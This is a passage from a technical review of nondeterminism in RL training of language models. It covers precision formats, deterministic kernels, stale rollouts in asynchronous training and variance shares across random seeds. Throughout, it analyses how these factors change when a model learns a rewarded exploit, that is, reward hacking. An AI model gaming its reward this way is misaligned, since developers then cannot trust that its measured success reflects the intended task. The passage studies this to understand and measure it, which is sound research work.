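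The three models were mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can make the router send a token to a different subnetwork, which can change the output a lot. The differences in an ordinary model were small and looked like BF16 rounding, while a mixture-of-experts model also had a few extreme ones. After training, the average of e^ε was about 7, but the average of its square was 9.2 million. A few tokens can therefore dominate an uncorrected importance-weighted update.

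### The dispute over FP16

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that BF16 is the root cause of the mismatch. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 has ten fraction bits and BF16 has seven, so FP16 numbers are eight times as closely spaced. FP16 also has a much smaller range, with a maximum of about 65,000. Very small gradients can round to zero, so trainers multiply the loss by a large number before computing the gradients, then divide the gradients by the same number.

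Qi and colleagues found that FP16 reduced the mismatch over whole responses by a factor of about 24. They then trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it initially solved 20% to 80% of the time. A model trained with a reliable method should eventually solve nearly all of them.

| Method | Format | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73% or 84%, depending on the software | collapsed |
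| GRPO, capped ratio for each token | BF16 | 82% or 88% | collapsed |
| GRPO, discarding responses with extreme ratios | BF16 | 95% | stable but slow |
| Importance-weighted policy gradient | FP16 | 99% | stable |

FP16 was also more stable with LoRA, with a 14-billion-parameter model and with a mixture-of-experts model.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, disagree. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics in BF16, it collapsed after about 300 steps, and a run in FP16 collapsed similarly. They argue that the mismatch grows because of how training changes the weights. Reducing the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch small but slowed early learning.

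As a compromise, Zhang, Li and colleagues start with the higher learning rate and repeatedly halve it, down to a tenth of its original value. They time the halvings by when responses suddenly become longer. In the 4-billion-parameter model, response length rose from about 1,000 tokens to over 3,000 around step 110. Halving the rate every 204 steps kept training stable, while halving it every 250 steps only delayed the collapse. The same schedule stabilised the FP16 run. They also prove that the gradient error grows at most with the square of the response length, so tripling the length allows up to nine times the error.

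The two papers also report different results on which corrections work. Capping each token's ratio failed in Qi and colleagues' experiments but was the only correction that prevented a collapse in those of Zhang, Li and colleagues. The models, data and training settings differed, and both papers seem to rely mostly on single runs.

Other experiments suggest that BF16 alone doesn't cause the collapse. Ke and colleagues kept BF16 and prevented the collapse by changing where the trainer rounds. Xin and colleagues repeated the BF16 recipe of Qi and colleagues with ordinary software, and the reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 between steps 299 and 500. When the generator and trainer matched exactly, the reward was still rising in BF16 and reached 0.843 by step 600.

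Both sides could be partly right. FP16 makes the initial mismatch smaller, and a lower learning rate slows its growth. If training amplifies the mismatch, starting with a smaller one could prevent a collapse in a short run but only postpone it in a longer or more aggressive one. Checking this would require testing each remedy alone and both together, on the same recipe with several seeds.

None of these studies counted exploits. A collapse could stop a run before it learns an exploit or distort the updates that would reinforce one, so a comparison of exploit rates should report collapsed runs separately.

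### Making a run repeat exactly

A fully repeatable run needs fixed arithmetic and scheduling as well as fixed seeds. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, describe how verl does this:

1. The trainer seeds its random number generators and uses deterministic operations where they exist.
2. Every process receives the same environment settings, including one that fixes how Python orders some of its data.
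3. vLLM uses batch-invariant kernels and a seed for each request.
4. Each request has a fixed priority, and a fixed rule chooses which copy of the server handles it.
5. If a reward model scores the answers, it processes them one at a time.

Running verl deterministically typically reduces throughput by 10% to 30%, and by much more with a reward model. A few GPU operations have no deterministic version, and when a run uses one, verl prints a warning and continues.

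SGLang offers a similar option. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a sampler that computes its random numbers directly from the seed, so that other requests in the batch can't affect them. Two training runs of Qwen3-8B had identical curves when they combined this sampler with slime (a reinforcement learning framework) and a deterministic backward pass.

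Making runs exactly repeatable doesn't remove the mismatch between generating and training software. LMSYS left matching SGLang's probabilities to the trainer's for future work, so a run that collapses because of the mismatch could collapse the same way every time. vLLM's developers report checking every kernel in vLLM and in TorchTitan, a PyTorch training library, until both gave identical probabilities. Over 100 steps on grade-school mathematics, the matched run reached a higher reward than the mismatched one. It ran on one machine, alternating between generation and training, a setup that is uncommon in large-scale training.

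Large models bring a further difficulty, because they often spread each matrix multiplication over several GPUs. Each GPU adds up its own part, and the parts are then combined, so the number of GPUs changes the order of addition. Generators often use several GPUs this way, while trainers divide the work differently. Batch-invariant kernels don't solve this. Zhang, Ding and colleagues instead always add numbers in the same tree of pairs:

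((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h))

One GPU can compute the whole tree, two can compute half each, or four can compute a pair each, and the result is the same. In a test with Qwen3-1.7B on grade-school mathematics, the fully matched run solved 73% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 68% for batch-invariant kernels alone and 60% for ordinary kernels.

Early systems for repeatable generation were slow. On a test that ordinary vLLM finished in 26 seconds, Thinking Machines' system took 55 seconds at first and 42 after an improvement to the attention kernel. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that if one request in a batch needs a repeatable answer, switching to batch-invariant kernels can reduce the whole batch's throughput by 56%. It instead proposes generating tokens with fast kernels, checking them with a fixed order of addition, and redoing any that differ. This works best when only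 a few requests need to be repeatable, but in a repeatable training run all of them do.

Xin and colleagues greatly reduced the overhead of batch invariance. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the software switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the choice of kernels in advance for the expected workload.

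| System | Cost compared with ordinary software |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, improved version | generation takes 62% longer |
| LMSYS, SGLang | generation takes 34% longer on average |
| Hu and colleagues, verl | throughput of the whole run falls by 10–30% |
| Zhang, Ding and colleagues, tree of pairs | generation takes 22–63% longer |
| Xin and colleagues, Detent | generation takes 4–17% longer per token |

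Performance figures for deterministic methods come from different models, hardware and workloads, so they are only roughly comparable. In Detent's own tests, the built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as ordinary generation. With a matched trainer, Detent made reinforcement learning up to 18% slower per token. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads every batch to a fixed shape, which gives 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels. DeepSeek-AI uses batch-invariant, deterministic kernels in DeepSeek-V4 and reports minimal overhead, so the method is practical for very large models.

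### Why agent tasks still don't repeat

verl's full determinism covers only tasks in which the model writes a single response. An agent alternates between writing and using tools, such as running code. Hu and colleagues point out that a tool call takes a different amount of time in each run, so the agent's next request reaches vLLM at a different point in the queue. verl also gives agent rollouts random identifiers and no fixed priorities. Developers could change that, but they couldn't fix the timing of the tools.

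Batch-invariant kernels stop the order of requests from affecting the arithmetic, but the order can still affect which copy of the server handles a request. In verl, each copy has a different seed, so the same request can produce different responses on different copies. Xin and colleagues name agent training as the next target for Detent.

The tools can also return different results. A web page may have changed, or a slow test may time out in one run and finish in another. The model then continues from a different text, so the two rollouts can diverge even if the arithmetic is repeatable.

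## Stale rollouts in asynchronous training

Rollouts vary greatly in length. In the data behind *DORA*, the longest 1% are more than ten times as long as the median. In synchronous training, most GPUs sit idle until the slowest rollout in the batch finishes. Asynchronous training removes the wait by generating and training at the same time, but the trainer then learns from rollouts produced by older weights. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cut the training time of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 41.0 to 14.8 hours with this method. The model's score on competition mathematics was about the same, at 42.2% compared with 42.0% for synchronous training.

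### How it works

AReaL, the system that Fu and colleagues built, generates and trains on separate GPUs:

1. A controller sends prompts to the generators, which write rollouts without pausing between batches.
2. A reward program scores each finished rollout and adds it to a buffer.
3. As soon as the buffer holds enough rollouts for a batch, the trainer takes the oldest ones and updates the model. It uses each rollout only once.
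4. The trainer sends the new weights to the generators, which interrupt their unfinished rollouts, load the weights and carry on from the same token.

Some rollouts take much longer than others, so a batch usually mixes rollouts from several versions of the model. Because of step 4, a single long rollout can also begin under one version and end under another.

The controller limits how far generation can run ahead. It starts a new rollout only if

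⌊(N − 1)/B⌋ ≤ i + η

Here, N is the number of rollouts started so far, including the new one, B is the number of rollouts in a batch, i is the number of updates so far, and η is the maximum staleness. With B = 100, i = 10 and η = 8, the controller can have started up to 1,900 rollouts. The trainer has used 1,000 of these, so at most 900 are in progress or in the buffer. Setting η to zero makes training synchronous.

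Like AReaL, *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) changes the weights in the middle of a rollout, but it keeps the stored calculations for earlier tokens, whereas AReaL recomputes them with the new weights. DORA uses the same weights for an entire rollout, so several versions of the model generate rollouts at the same time.

When weights change mid-rollout, the earliest tokens are the stalest. If a rollout takes ten minutes to generate and each update takes one minute, the rollout's first tokens come from weights about ten updates old by the time it reaches the trainer, while its last tokens come from nearly current weights.

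### Fixed lag and chance arrival times

A lag that is the same in every run is part of the training recipe, not a source of randomness. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, for example, the generators receive new weights every S updates, so the lag repeatedly rises from 0 to S − 1 and resets, following the same cycle in every run.

Rollout arrival times vary by chance. Suppose batch 20 has room for one more rollout, and two are almost finished. In one run, the first finishes a tenth of a second before the second and joins the batch. In another run, a busy machine delays the first, so the second joins instead. If only the first contains a rewarded exploit, update 20 reinforces the exploit in one run but not in the other. After that, the two runs have different weights and sample different rollouts, even if all their seeds are the same.

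Updating the weights mid-rollout is another way timing can make runs diverge. New weights might arrive at token 5,000 in one run and at token 5,040 in another. The two runs then generate the 40 tokens in between with different weights, so the same random number can select a different token in each run.

A rollout's staleness also depends on timing. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates staleness that builds up while the model generates a rollout from staleness that builds up while the finished rollout waits in the buffer. Staleness from waiting was higher in runs with a persistent backlog.

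If the trainer eventually uses every rollout, a change in arrival order delays an exploit by only a batch or so. The change probably has a larger effect indirectly, by slightly altering the weights, which leads to new random draws later, much as rounding errors do. No published study seems to have repeated an asynchronous run with every seed fixed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Timing matters more when a system discards late rollouts. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, starts more rollouts than it needs, accepts the first full batch and cancels the rest. In one step it cancelled 48 of 561 rollouts. At that rate, a rollout that finds an exploit and takes an average time to finish has about a 9% chance of never reaching the trainer, and a slower one has a higher chance.

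### Correcting for stale rollouts

Importance ratios, which correct for the mismatch between generating and training software, can also correct for staleness. For each token,

ratio = probability under the model in training / probability under the version that wrote it

The ratio includes the mismatch. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) points out that this mismatch remains even at zero lag.

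Most recipes truncate large ratios:

weight = min(ratio, c)

Piché and colleagues set the cap c to 5. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried caps of 4, 5 and 8 and found no significant difference.

Uneven weights make a batch less informative. The usual measure is the effective sample size, which for N weights w, as a share of the batch, is

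(sum of w)² / (N × sum of w²)

Four rollouts with weights 1, 1, 1 and 5 have an effective sample size of 64/112, or 57%, so they carry about as much information as 2.3 fresh rollouts. In PipelineRL, some tokens were more than 50,000 rollouts old, or about 49 updates. The effective sample size was still similar to that of conventional training with eight updates per batch of rollouts, probably because most tokens were much fresher.

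PPO's clipping rule also causes a problem with stale rollouts. PPO stops reinforcing a token once the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under a reference version exceeds a limit, often 1.2. If the reference is an old version, clipping holds the model close to it. AReaL therefore clips relative to the weights just before the update and uses a separate ratio to correct for the older version that generated the tokens.

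### A toy model of a growing exploit

A toy model shows how lag could affect an exploit. Suppose the exploit depends on a single token, each sampled exploit gives the model the same push, and with fresh rollouts the exploit's propensity grows by 10% per step. With rollouts that are eight updates old, the number of exploits in a batch reflects the propensity eight steps ago. If the propensity now grows at rate x, it was e^(−8x) times its current value then, so

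x = 0.1 × e^(−8x)

The solution is x ≈ 0.061, so growth slows from 10% to about 6% per step. The same equation with other lags gives:

| Lag in updates | Growth per step without correction | Steps to grow from 0.01% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 62 |
| 1 | 9.1% | 68 |
| 4 | 7.4% | 84 |
| 8 | 6.1% | 101 |
| 32 | 3.4% | 184 |

Exact correction restores the average growth but makes it more random. At 10% growth per step, the propensity rises by a factor of about 2.2 in eight updates (e^0.8). Exploits are therefore 2.2 times rarer in the stale batch than in a fresh one, but each has a ratio of 2.2. The same average push comes from fewer exploits with larger weights, so its variance is 2.2 times as high. If fresh batches contain one exploit on average, 37% of them contain none, compared with 64% of stale batches.

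Truncation restores part of the slowdown. Growth is 9.4% per step with a cap of 2 and 7.9% with a cap of 1.5. A cap of 5 has no effect at a lag of eight, but it limits growth to 6.4% at a lag of 32.

Clipping relative to the old version of the model would slow the exploit's growth far more. Updates would stop reinforcing the exploit's token once its probability had risen by 20% since the rollout was generated. The exploit could then grow by only about 20% every eight updates, or 2.3% per update, which is slower than with no correction.

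The toy model leaves out several things. Before discovery, rewards haven't yet begun to raise the exploit's propensity, so stale rollouts are about as likely as fresh ones to contain the exploit, and lag mainly delays the first update on it by eight steps. Growth may also be much slower than 10% per step while the exploit is rare, as Lyu and colleagues' results suggest. The propensity would then hardly change in eight updates, and lag would have little effect until growth sped up.

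Advantages can become outdated too, which *COPC* (2026) treats as a separate problem from outdated probabilities. Suppose a rollout with an exploit was the only success in its original group of eight, which gave it an advantage of about 2.5. By the time the trainer uses that rollout, six of eight rollouts in a fresh group might contain the exploit, each with an advantage of only 0.54. The stale rollout then pushes the model too hard towards the exploit, which offsets some of the slowdown.

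### How much lag training tolerates

Fu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model using both ordinary PPO and their corrected version, with different limits on staleness. The table gives scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

| Maximum staleness | Ordinary PPO | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0% | – |
| 1 | 41.8% | 42.1% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 41.8% |
| 4 | 23.3% | 42.2% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 41.0% |
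| 16 | 35.8% | 38.7% |
| unlimited | 34.0% | 36.9% |

The paper concludes that more staleness consistently harms ordinary PPO, but the worst score, 23.3%, comes at a staleness limit of 4, not at the highest limits. Each score comes from a single run with seed 1, so the 23.3% may reflect one unlucky run. In a smaller version of the experiment on eight GPUs, corrected runs scored between 29.9% and 34.1%, with no clear trend from a limit of 0 to a limit of 16, so differences of a few points mean little.

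Piché and colleagues also tested conventional training, which generates a large set of rollouts and then makes several model updates from it. Eight or 16 updates per set worked as well as PipelineRL for the same number of rollouts. Training was slower and unstable with 32 updates, and it diverged with 64.

Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, tested a much longer lag by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics for 100 updates and refreshing the generator's weights only once, after update 96. With three prompt orders, accuracy ended at 11.4%, 28.0% and 9.9% without correction, and at 76.4%, 78.1% and 78.5% with ratios capped at 2. The rollouts came from the starting model for almost the whole run, so a run like this can learn only exploits that the starting model already samples.

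A training recipe can include a correction that has no effect. Pan intended PPO's clipping to be a safeguard in his uncorrected runs, but the software compared the model's probabilities with ones the trainer had just recomputed, so the ratio was always exactly 1 and nothing was clipped.

Another of Pan's mistakes, a scripting error, gave three corrected runs the same prompt order. With weights refreshed every 64 updates, they scored 76.3%, 77.6% and 77.0%, a standard deviation of 0.7 points. After he fixed the error, two runs with new orders scored 78.5% and 80.8%. Those two and the first of the original three have a standard deviation of 2.3 points. This hints that order mattered more than rollout sampling, but a gap at least this large between the two standard deviations would occur about 8% of the time even if order had no effect.

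The learning rate affects how much lag uncorrected training can tolerate, because it determines how far the weights move in each update. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* tested two small Llama models, and both gave the same pattern:

| Updates between weight refreshes | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | collapsed | stable | stable |
| 16 | collapsed | collapsed | stable |
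| 32 | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |

Doubling the interval between refreshes roughly halves the highest stable learning rate. With 32 updates between refreshes, the larger model stayed stable in runs at learning rates of 8 × 10⁻⁸ and lower. Among the runs that collapsed, the interval did not affect the timing. Those at the highest learning rate collapsed after 64 updates, and those at the lowest after 320. The chosen lag and learning rate cause this collapse, so it should happen in every run of the recipe, as it did in repeats with other seeds.

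This boundary doesn't carry over to other recipes. Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model stably for 7,400 steps with their recipe, ScaleRL, which allows a lag of up to eight updates at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The Llama models collapsed at that combination of lag and learning rate. The capped ratios probably helped ScaleRL, but the model, data and batch size may also have contributed. ScaleRL worked equally well with lag limits of four and eight updates.

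| Study | Lag that worked | Correction | Repeated training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | up to 8 updates for mathematics, 4 for code | separate ratio and clipping | none |
| Piché and colleagues | about 49 updates for the stalest tokens | ratio capped at 5 | none reported |
| Khatri and colleagues | up to 8 updates | capped ratio | three runs of the final recipe |
| Pan | one refresh in 100 updates | ratio capped at 2 | three prompt orders |
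| *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* | 8 to 32 updates between refreshes, at low enough learning rates | none | three seeds, for one model and one interval |

Khatri and colleagues' repeated runs give the best evidence of how much chance affects a large asynchronous run. They fitted a curve to the pass rate of each of three independent runs and estimated the level at which it would flatten out. This ceiling was about 0.61 and varied by at most 0.015 across the runs. Arrival times presumably differed between the runs, along with everything else that varies by chance, so together these sources had little effect on the estimated ceiling.

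All five studies measured reward or accuracy on mathematics or code, and none counted exploits.

### Do quick exploits arrive first?

Short rollouts tend to finish first, so they can dominate the first batches. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports this bias, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that it could make a model associate length with reward. If an exploit is quicker than solving the task as intended, early batches could also contain too many exploits. This remains a hypothesis because nobody seems to have compared exploit rates between rollouts that finish early and late.

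Suppose 1,024 rollouts start together, 1% of them are exploits, and the exploits all finish before any other rollout. If the first batch takes the first 256 rollouts to finish, it contains all ten or so exploits, which make up 4% of the batch. Once the system is running steadily, exploits finish as often as they start, so their share returns to 1%. Many recipes begin with a very low learning rate, which weakens the first updates.

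GRPO weakens the effect further because it can't calculate advantages until a whole group is complete. A single quick exploit therefore can't be used for training until the slowest rollout in its group finishes. Only groups in which most rollouts are short arrive early.

The bias can persist if the system keeps only the fastest rollouts in each group. *RollPacker* (2025), which speeds up synchronous training, starts 25% more responses per prompt than it needs in most rounds and keeps the first to finish. If it starts ten and keeps eight, a quick exploit always stays and makes up an eighth of the group instead of a tenth. An exploit among the two slowest responses never reaches the trainer. These rounds reduced the longest response by a factor of up to 8.9, so the selection can be strong. RollPacker moves prompts with long responses to separate rounds so that training doesn't lose them.

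Some exploits take longer to generate than others. Lyu and colleagues studied one that was a single "{", about as short as an answer can be. In *SimHack*, the model had to write an extra function to exploit the main loophole, which would normally make the answer longer. The same bias could therefore speed up one exploit and delay another.

Developers have several ways to reduce the bias:

- DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's training system can discard short rollouts that return early.
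- Solar Open 2's developers generate several batches' worth of rollouts before the first update, then fill each batch with rollouts from across the range of lengths.
- *VenusRL* (2026) gives top priority to a rollout that is about to exceed the staleness limit, so that newer, shorter ones can't delay it further.

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) trains a model to do machine-learning engineering. Fast tasks could have crowded out slow ones, but the bias between tasks was small. In two asynchronous runs, the number of steps for each task stayed within two steps of the median. This doesn't rule out a bias between quick and slow rollouts for the same task.

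Limits on staleness can themselves bias training against long rollouts, which are more likely to become stale before the model finishes writing them. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* warns that rejecting the stalest rollouts may remove more of the harder problems. Solar Open 2's system drops a rollout if too few of its tokens are fresh. Such a rule would be more likely to discard a rollout containing an exploit that takes an agent many steps, even if the exploit had earned the reward.

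## How small differences grow, and what has been measured

A late rollout or a rounding error changes very little by itself, but it can make two runs diverge because in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training data. A changed rollout changes the next update, and the updated model then generates different rollouts for every later prompt.

### From one token to a different run

Suppose two runs are identical until one token differs in one rollout and turns a correct answer into a wrong one, leaving one success in a group of eight rollouts instead of two. The remaining success has the same text in both runs, but its advantage rises from 1.62 to 2.47, and the update changes for the whole group.

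After that update, nearly every token probability differs slightly between the two runs. If this changes one sampled token in 10,000, as in the earlier rounding example, and each rollout has 1,000 tokens, about 24 of a step's 256 rollouts change. The chance that none change is less than one in a hundred billion. The next update then differs because of about 24 rollouts instead of one.

Identical seeds don't prevent this. Once the text differs, the sampler applies the same random numbers to different token probabilities, so the rest of the rollout is in effect a new sample. Two runs with the same sampling seed can therefore soon differ about as much as two runs with different ones. The other seeds still have some effect, because they give both runs the same prompts in the same order and the same initial LoRA weights.

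In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone call this growth a "cascading effect". In reinforcement learning, a difference grows through the data as well as the weights, whereas in supervised training it can grow only through the weights, because the examples stay the same.

Different rollouts can still lead to the same result. A common skill earns reward in every batch, so luck in single rollouts mostly averages out. A rare exploit may earn reward only a few times at first, so early luck matters more. If early luck doubles the exploit's propensity, Lyu and colleagues' one-over-exposure law implies that the time to onset falls by about half.

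### First-order and total shares

To compare sources of randomness, researchers can divide up the variance of an outcome Y, such as the final score or the step of onset. Let X be one source and Z all the others together. The law of total variance states that

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

Here E[Y | X] is the average outcome of all runs that share a particular draw of X, for example one set of starting weights. The first term is the variance that X explains alone, and the second is the variance that remains among runs with the same X. The *first-order share* of X is

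Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

The *total share* of X is the variance that remains when only X varies and everything else stays fixed, averaged over where the rest is fixed:

E[Var(Y | Z)] / Var(Y)

The total share of X also includes interactions, where the effect of X depends on the other sources. If the sources are independent, the total share of X equals 100% minus the first-order share of Z.

If pairs of runs share X and differ in every other source of randomness, the correlation between their outcomes estimates the first-order share. If pairs differ only in X, half the average squared difference between their outcomes, divided by the full variance, estimates the total share.

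The two can differ greatly. Suppose a run has only two sources of randomness, each equally likely to come out heads or tails.

| Outcome of the run | First-order share of each source | Total share of each source |
|---|---|---|
| score equals the number of heads | 50% | 50% |
| learns the exploit if both are heads | 33% | 67% |
| learns the exploit if exactly one is heads | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, knowing one source doesn't help predict the outcome, because the chance of learning the exploit is 50% either way. But changing either source always changes the outcome. A very sensitive training run resembles this row but has more sources. Every total share can be large while every first-order share is near zero. In that case, it makes little sense to ask which source caused a particular run to learn the exploit, because changing any of them could have prevented it.

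For independent sources, the first-order shares add up to at most 100% and the total shares to at least 100%. A sum of total shares well above 100% is therefore a sign that the sources interact.

A source with a small first-order share can still matter when the outcome is yes or no. If half of all runs learn an exploit, the variance of that outcome is 0.25. A source that moves a run's chance of learning the exploit between 40% and 60% contributes a variance of 0.01, so its first-order share is only 4%.

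### Freeing one source at a time

Nagarajan and colleagues trained networks to play the Atari game Breakout with deep Q-learning, which learns to predict the future score after each possible action. They used separate seeded generators for exploration, the selection of training examples and other random choices, and switched the GPU to deterministic operations. Five runs with the same seeds then gave identical results. Next they let one source of randomness vary at a time, with five runs for each.

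| Source that varies | Average final score | Standard deviation, final score | Standard deviation, best score in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 146.7 | 0 | 0 |
| selection of training examples | 132.8 | 8.9 | 33.0 |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 8.8 |
| exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17.0 |
| starting weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 31.0 |

In a sixth group, the game sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one. The average score fell to 29, so the spread in that group isn't comparable with the spread in the others.

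GPU arithmetic alone produced a spread of 12% of the average score. Rounding errors took tens of thousands of game steps to change any action. Apart from deliberate random moves, the network picks the action with the highest predicted score, and a tiny error rarely changes which action that is. When a language model samples hundreds of thousands of tokens per training step, rounding errors have many more chances to change a token early.

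The ranking of the sources is uncertain. With five runs, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation goes from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, if scores are roughly normal. The selection of training examples produced the smallest spread in final scores. It produced the largest spread in best scores because one run scored over 200. Nagarajan and colleagues could distinguish the effect of starting weights on final scores from that of GPU arithmetic only at the 10% significance level. They had no group in which every source varied, so the total variance is unknown and the share due to each source can't be calculated.

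### Pairs that share a beginning

In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) ran an experiment that estimates the combined first-order share of starting weights and first experience (the data an agent collects with random actions before training). Their agents learned to control simulated bodies from images, on five tasks chosen for their high variance. For each task, the researchers drew ten combinations of starting weights and first experience, then started two runs from each and let everything else differ. The scores of the paired runs were barely correlated, so the combined first-order share was near zero.

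This estimate is imprecise. With ten pairs, a measured correlation of zero at one point in training is consistent with true values from about −0.6 to 0.6. Pooling all five tasks narrows the range to about ±0.3, which means the estimate could easily miss a first-order share of 20%.

Bjorck and colleagues' data don't fully support their conclusion that starting weights and first experience have little effect on final performance. They do suggest that no starting weights or first experience are consistently better than others. But different starting weights could still change the outcome of almost every run, raising or lowering performance depending on the other sources of randomness. The large spread from starting weights in Breakout is evidence that they can have this effect, so the two studies would be compatible even if they had used the same tasks and algorithms.

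Much of the variance came from runs that failed completely. On the walking task, several of 40 runs had not improved after 500 of the 1,000 episodes, and most of these never did. The agent's network uses a function to squeeze its outputs into the range from −1 to 1. When the outputs are very large, this function is almost flat, so the gradient nearly vanishes and the agent hardly learns. All runs seemed to start in this state, but most escaped it.

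Rescaling the second-to-last layer's values to a fixed length, along with other changes, reduced the average standard deviation across 21 tasks by more than a factor of three without requiring a fixed seed. The training method therefore partly determines how much random differences grow.

### One source can reproduce nearly all the variance

Researchers can repeat training far more often with image classifiers. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, gave separate seeds to the starting weights, the order of the data and the random alterations of the training images. He ran each condition 4,000 times, training small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After 64 passes through the data, varying the starting weights alone gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.158 percentage points, against 0.160 when all three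 sources varied, which is a total share of about 98% of the variance. Varying either of the other two sources alone also gave nearly the full variance, so the three total shares add up to almost 300%.

If the starting weights have a total share of 98%, data order and image alterations together have a first-order share of about 2%, so a researcher who knew just those two could hardly predict whether a run will do well.

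The sensitivity builds up during training. After four passes, varying only the starting weights gave 26% less variance than varying everything. Jordan also multiplied a single weight by 1.001 before training and compared the result with an unaltered run using the same seeds. After 128 passes, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images on average, almost the same as the 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. Changing only the first batch, or the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect.

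Dodge and colleagues' fine-tuning runs show a similar pattern in a language model. On the paraphrase task, data order has a total share of about 90% and the new output layer about 94%, though randomness that neither seed controls may inflate both figures.

### Image generators and the limits of a single setting

In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) measured a less sensitive system: image generators trained to turn random noise into pictures. Training has three seeded sources of randomness: the starting weights, the data order and the fresh noise added at every step. They scored each model by its FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which compares statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones. Lower values are better, and the average was 34.7.

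With about 25 runs per condition, noise alone produced 77% of the full standard deviation, starting weights alone 67%, and data order alone 51%. Squaring these figures gives their shares of the variance, which are 59%, 45% and 25%. The shares add up to about 129%, which would be expected if the sources interact, but a rough 95% interval for the sum runs from 67% to 250%, so the result doesn't establish an interaction.

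A second experiment gives better evidence. Dufour and colleagues combined ten sets of starting weights with 15 pairings of data order and noise, and trained a model for each of the 150 combinations, two of which failed. The set of starting weights with the best average ranked first in only 5 of the 15 pairings. Most sets ranked in the top three in one pairing and the bottom three in another.

The experiment also allows a rough estimate of how much of the variance each source explains. Models with the same pairing of data order and noise differ only through the effect of the starting weights alone and the interaction between those weights and the pairing. The rankings of the ten sets of starting weights had an average correlation of 0.36 between pairings, so the weights alone explain about 36% of the variance within a pairing. The rankings of the 15 pairings hardly agreed from one set of starting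 weights to another. If these rank correlations are close to ordinary correlations, starting weights alone explain about 35% of the total variance, data order and noise together explain about 1%, and interactions between the weights and the pairing explain more than 60%.

By this estimate, the total share of the starting weights is close to 100%, not 45%. The 45% figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 20% to 100%. It also comes from a single setting of data order and noise, whereas a total share is an average over many settings. Most experiments that vary one source at a time, including Jordan's, also rely on a single setting of the other sources. This matters less in Jordan's case because the total shares of all three sources are near 100%.

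### Same-seed controls that disagree

A *same-seed control* repeats a run with every seed fixed, so any remaining spread comes from sources the seeds don't control, such as the order in which GPUs add numbers. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 50 times with the same seeds and 50 times with different ones. The standard deviation of accuracy with the same seeds was 74% of its value with different seeds, and for loss it was 87%. They conclude that GPU randomness outweighs the effects of starting weights and data order.

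Squaring these ratios gives total shares of 55% for accuracy (interval 31% to 96%) and 76% for loss (43% to 100%). Other sources can have equally large total shares, so a large one doesn't make a source dominant. The seeds' first-order share, calculated from the same numbers, is 45% for accuracy and 24% for loss. The reported spread in accuracy across seeds, 2.7 percentage points, is also more than ten times Jordan's on the same dataset, so Morin and Willetts may have swapped the figures for accuracy and loss.

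Dufour and colleagues trained 24 models with every seed fixed and found that GPU arithmetic had almost no effect on FID. The final weights typically differed by 5% to 6% of their overall size, but the standard deviation in FID was only 0.047, which accounts for about 1% of the full variance.

| Study and outcome | Source that varies alone | Standard deviation | When everything varies | Estimated total share |
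|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, accuracy | starting weights | 0.158 points | 0.160 points | 98% |
| Dodge and colleagues, paraphrase accuracy | data order | 5.8 points | 6.1 points | 90% |
| Dodge and colleagues, paraphrase accuracy | output layer | 5.9 points | 6.1 points | 94% |
| Dufour and colleagues, FID | training noise | 0.336 | 0.438 | 59% |
| Dufour and colleagues, FID | starting weights | 0.294 | 0.438 | 45% |
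| Dufour and colleagues, FID | data order | 0.221 | 0.438 | 25% |
| Dufour and colleagues, FID | GPU arithmetic | 0.047 | 0.438 | 1% |
| Morin and Willetts, accuracy | GPU arithmetic | 2.0 points | 2.7 points | 55% |
| Morin and Willetts, loss | GPU arithmetic | 0.0030 | 0.0035 | 76% |

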